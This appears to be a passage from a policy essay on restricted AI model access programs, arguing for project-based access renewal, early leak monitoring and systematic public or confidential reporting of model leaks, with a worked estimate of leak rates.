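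The case for short access periods is weaker. Because many leaks happen early, a provider that halves its program's length might lose half of the defensive benefit while reducing the risk of a leak by less than half. It makes more sense to give access for a particular project and ask participants to renew it, which closes forgotten accounts without cutting off people who are still repairing flaws. Providers should also watch for leaks most closely in the first days and, before announcing a model, check what their suppliers can access.

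### Reporting leaks

Public reporting of leaks would do the most to improve the estimates behind all of these decisions, but no developer of a restricted model appears to do it systematically. A useful report would state when the outsider's access began and ended, and when the provider noticed it. It would also state how the outsider gained access, how severe the leak was, whether the evidence amounts to proof, and how many people and organisations had access at the time. Developers should publish the number of participants even in periods without a leak.

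Even good reporting would take time to produce precise rates. If ten developers each ran a program with 200 organisations for a year and reported seven leaks in total, the rate would be 0.35% per organisation per year, with an exact 95% interval from 0.14% to 0.72%. That interval is only a little narrower than the present range, but it would describe hosted AI models alone and include leaks that no journalist heard about. Detection times would be useful sooner, because a few cases are enough to show whether providers usually take days or months to detect a leak.

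Developers have reasons to resist reporting leaks. A report could show other outsiders how to get in, so a developer should close the route first and leave out details that would help someone repeat the leak. Reporting also makes an honest developer look worse than one that never checks. To make the comparison fairer, developers should explain in each report how they look for leaks and how many staged leaks they caught.

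Suspected leaks are harder to disclose because a public accusation can damage an innocent partner. Developers could report them confidentially to a government body such as AISI or CAISI, which would publish yearly totals without naming anyone and move a case to the confirmed total if proof emerged. But a government might use such reports to justify shutting down a model, and Anthropic's experience in June would lead other developers to fear this. Companies will probably report suspicions more freely if the body that collects them can't order a shutdown.
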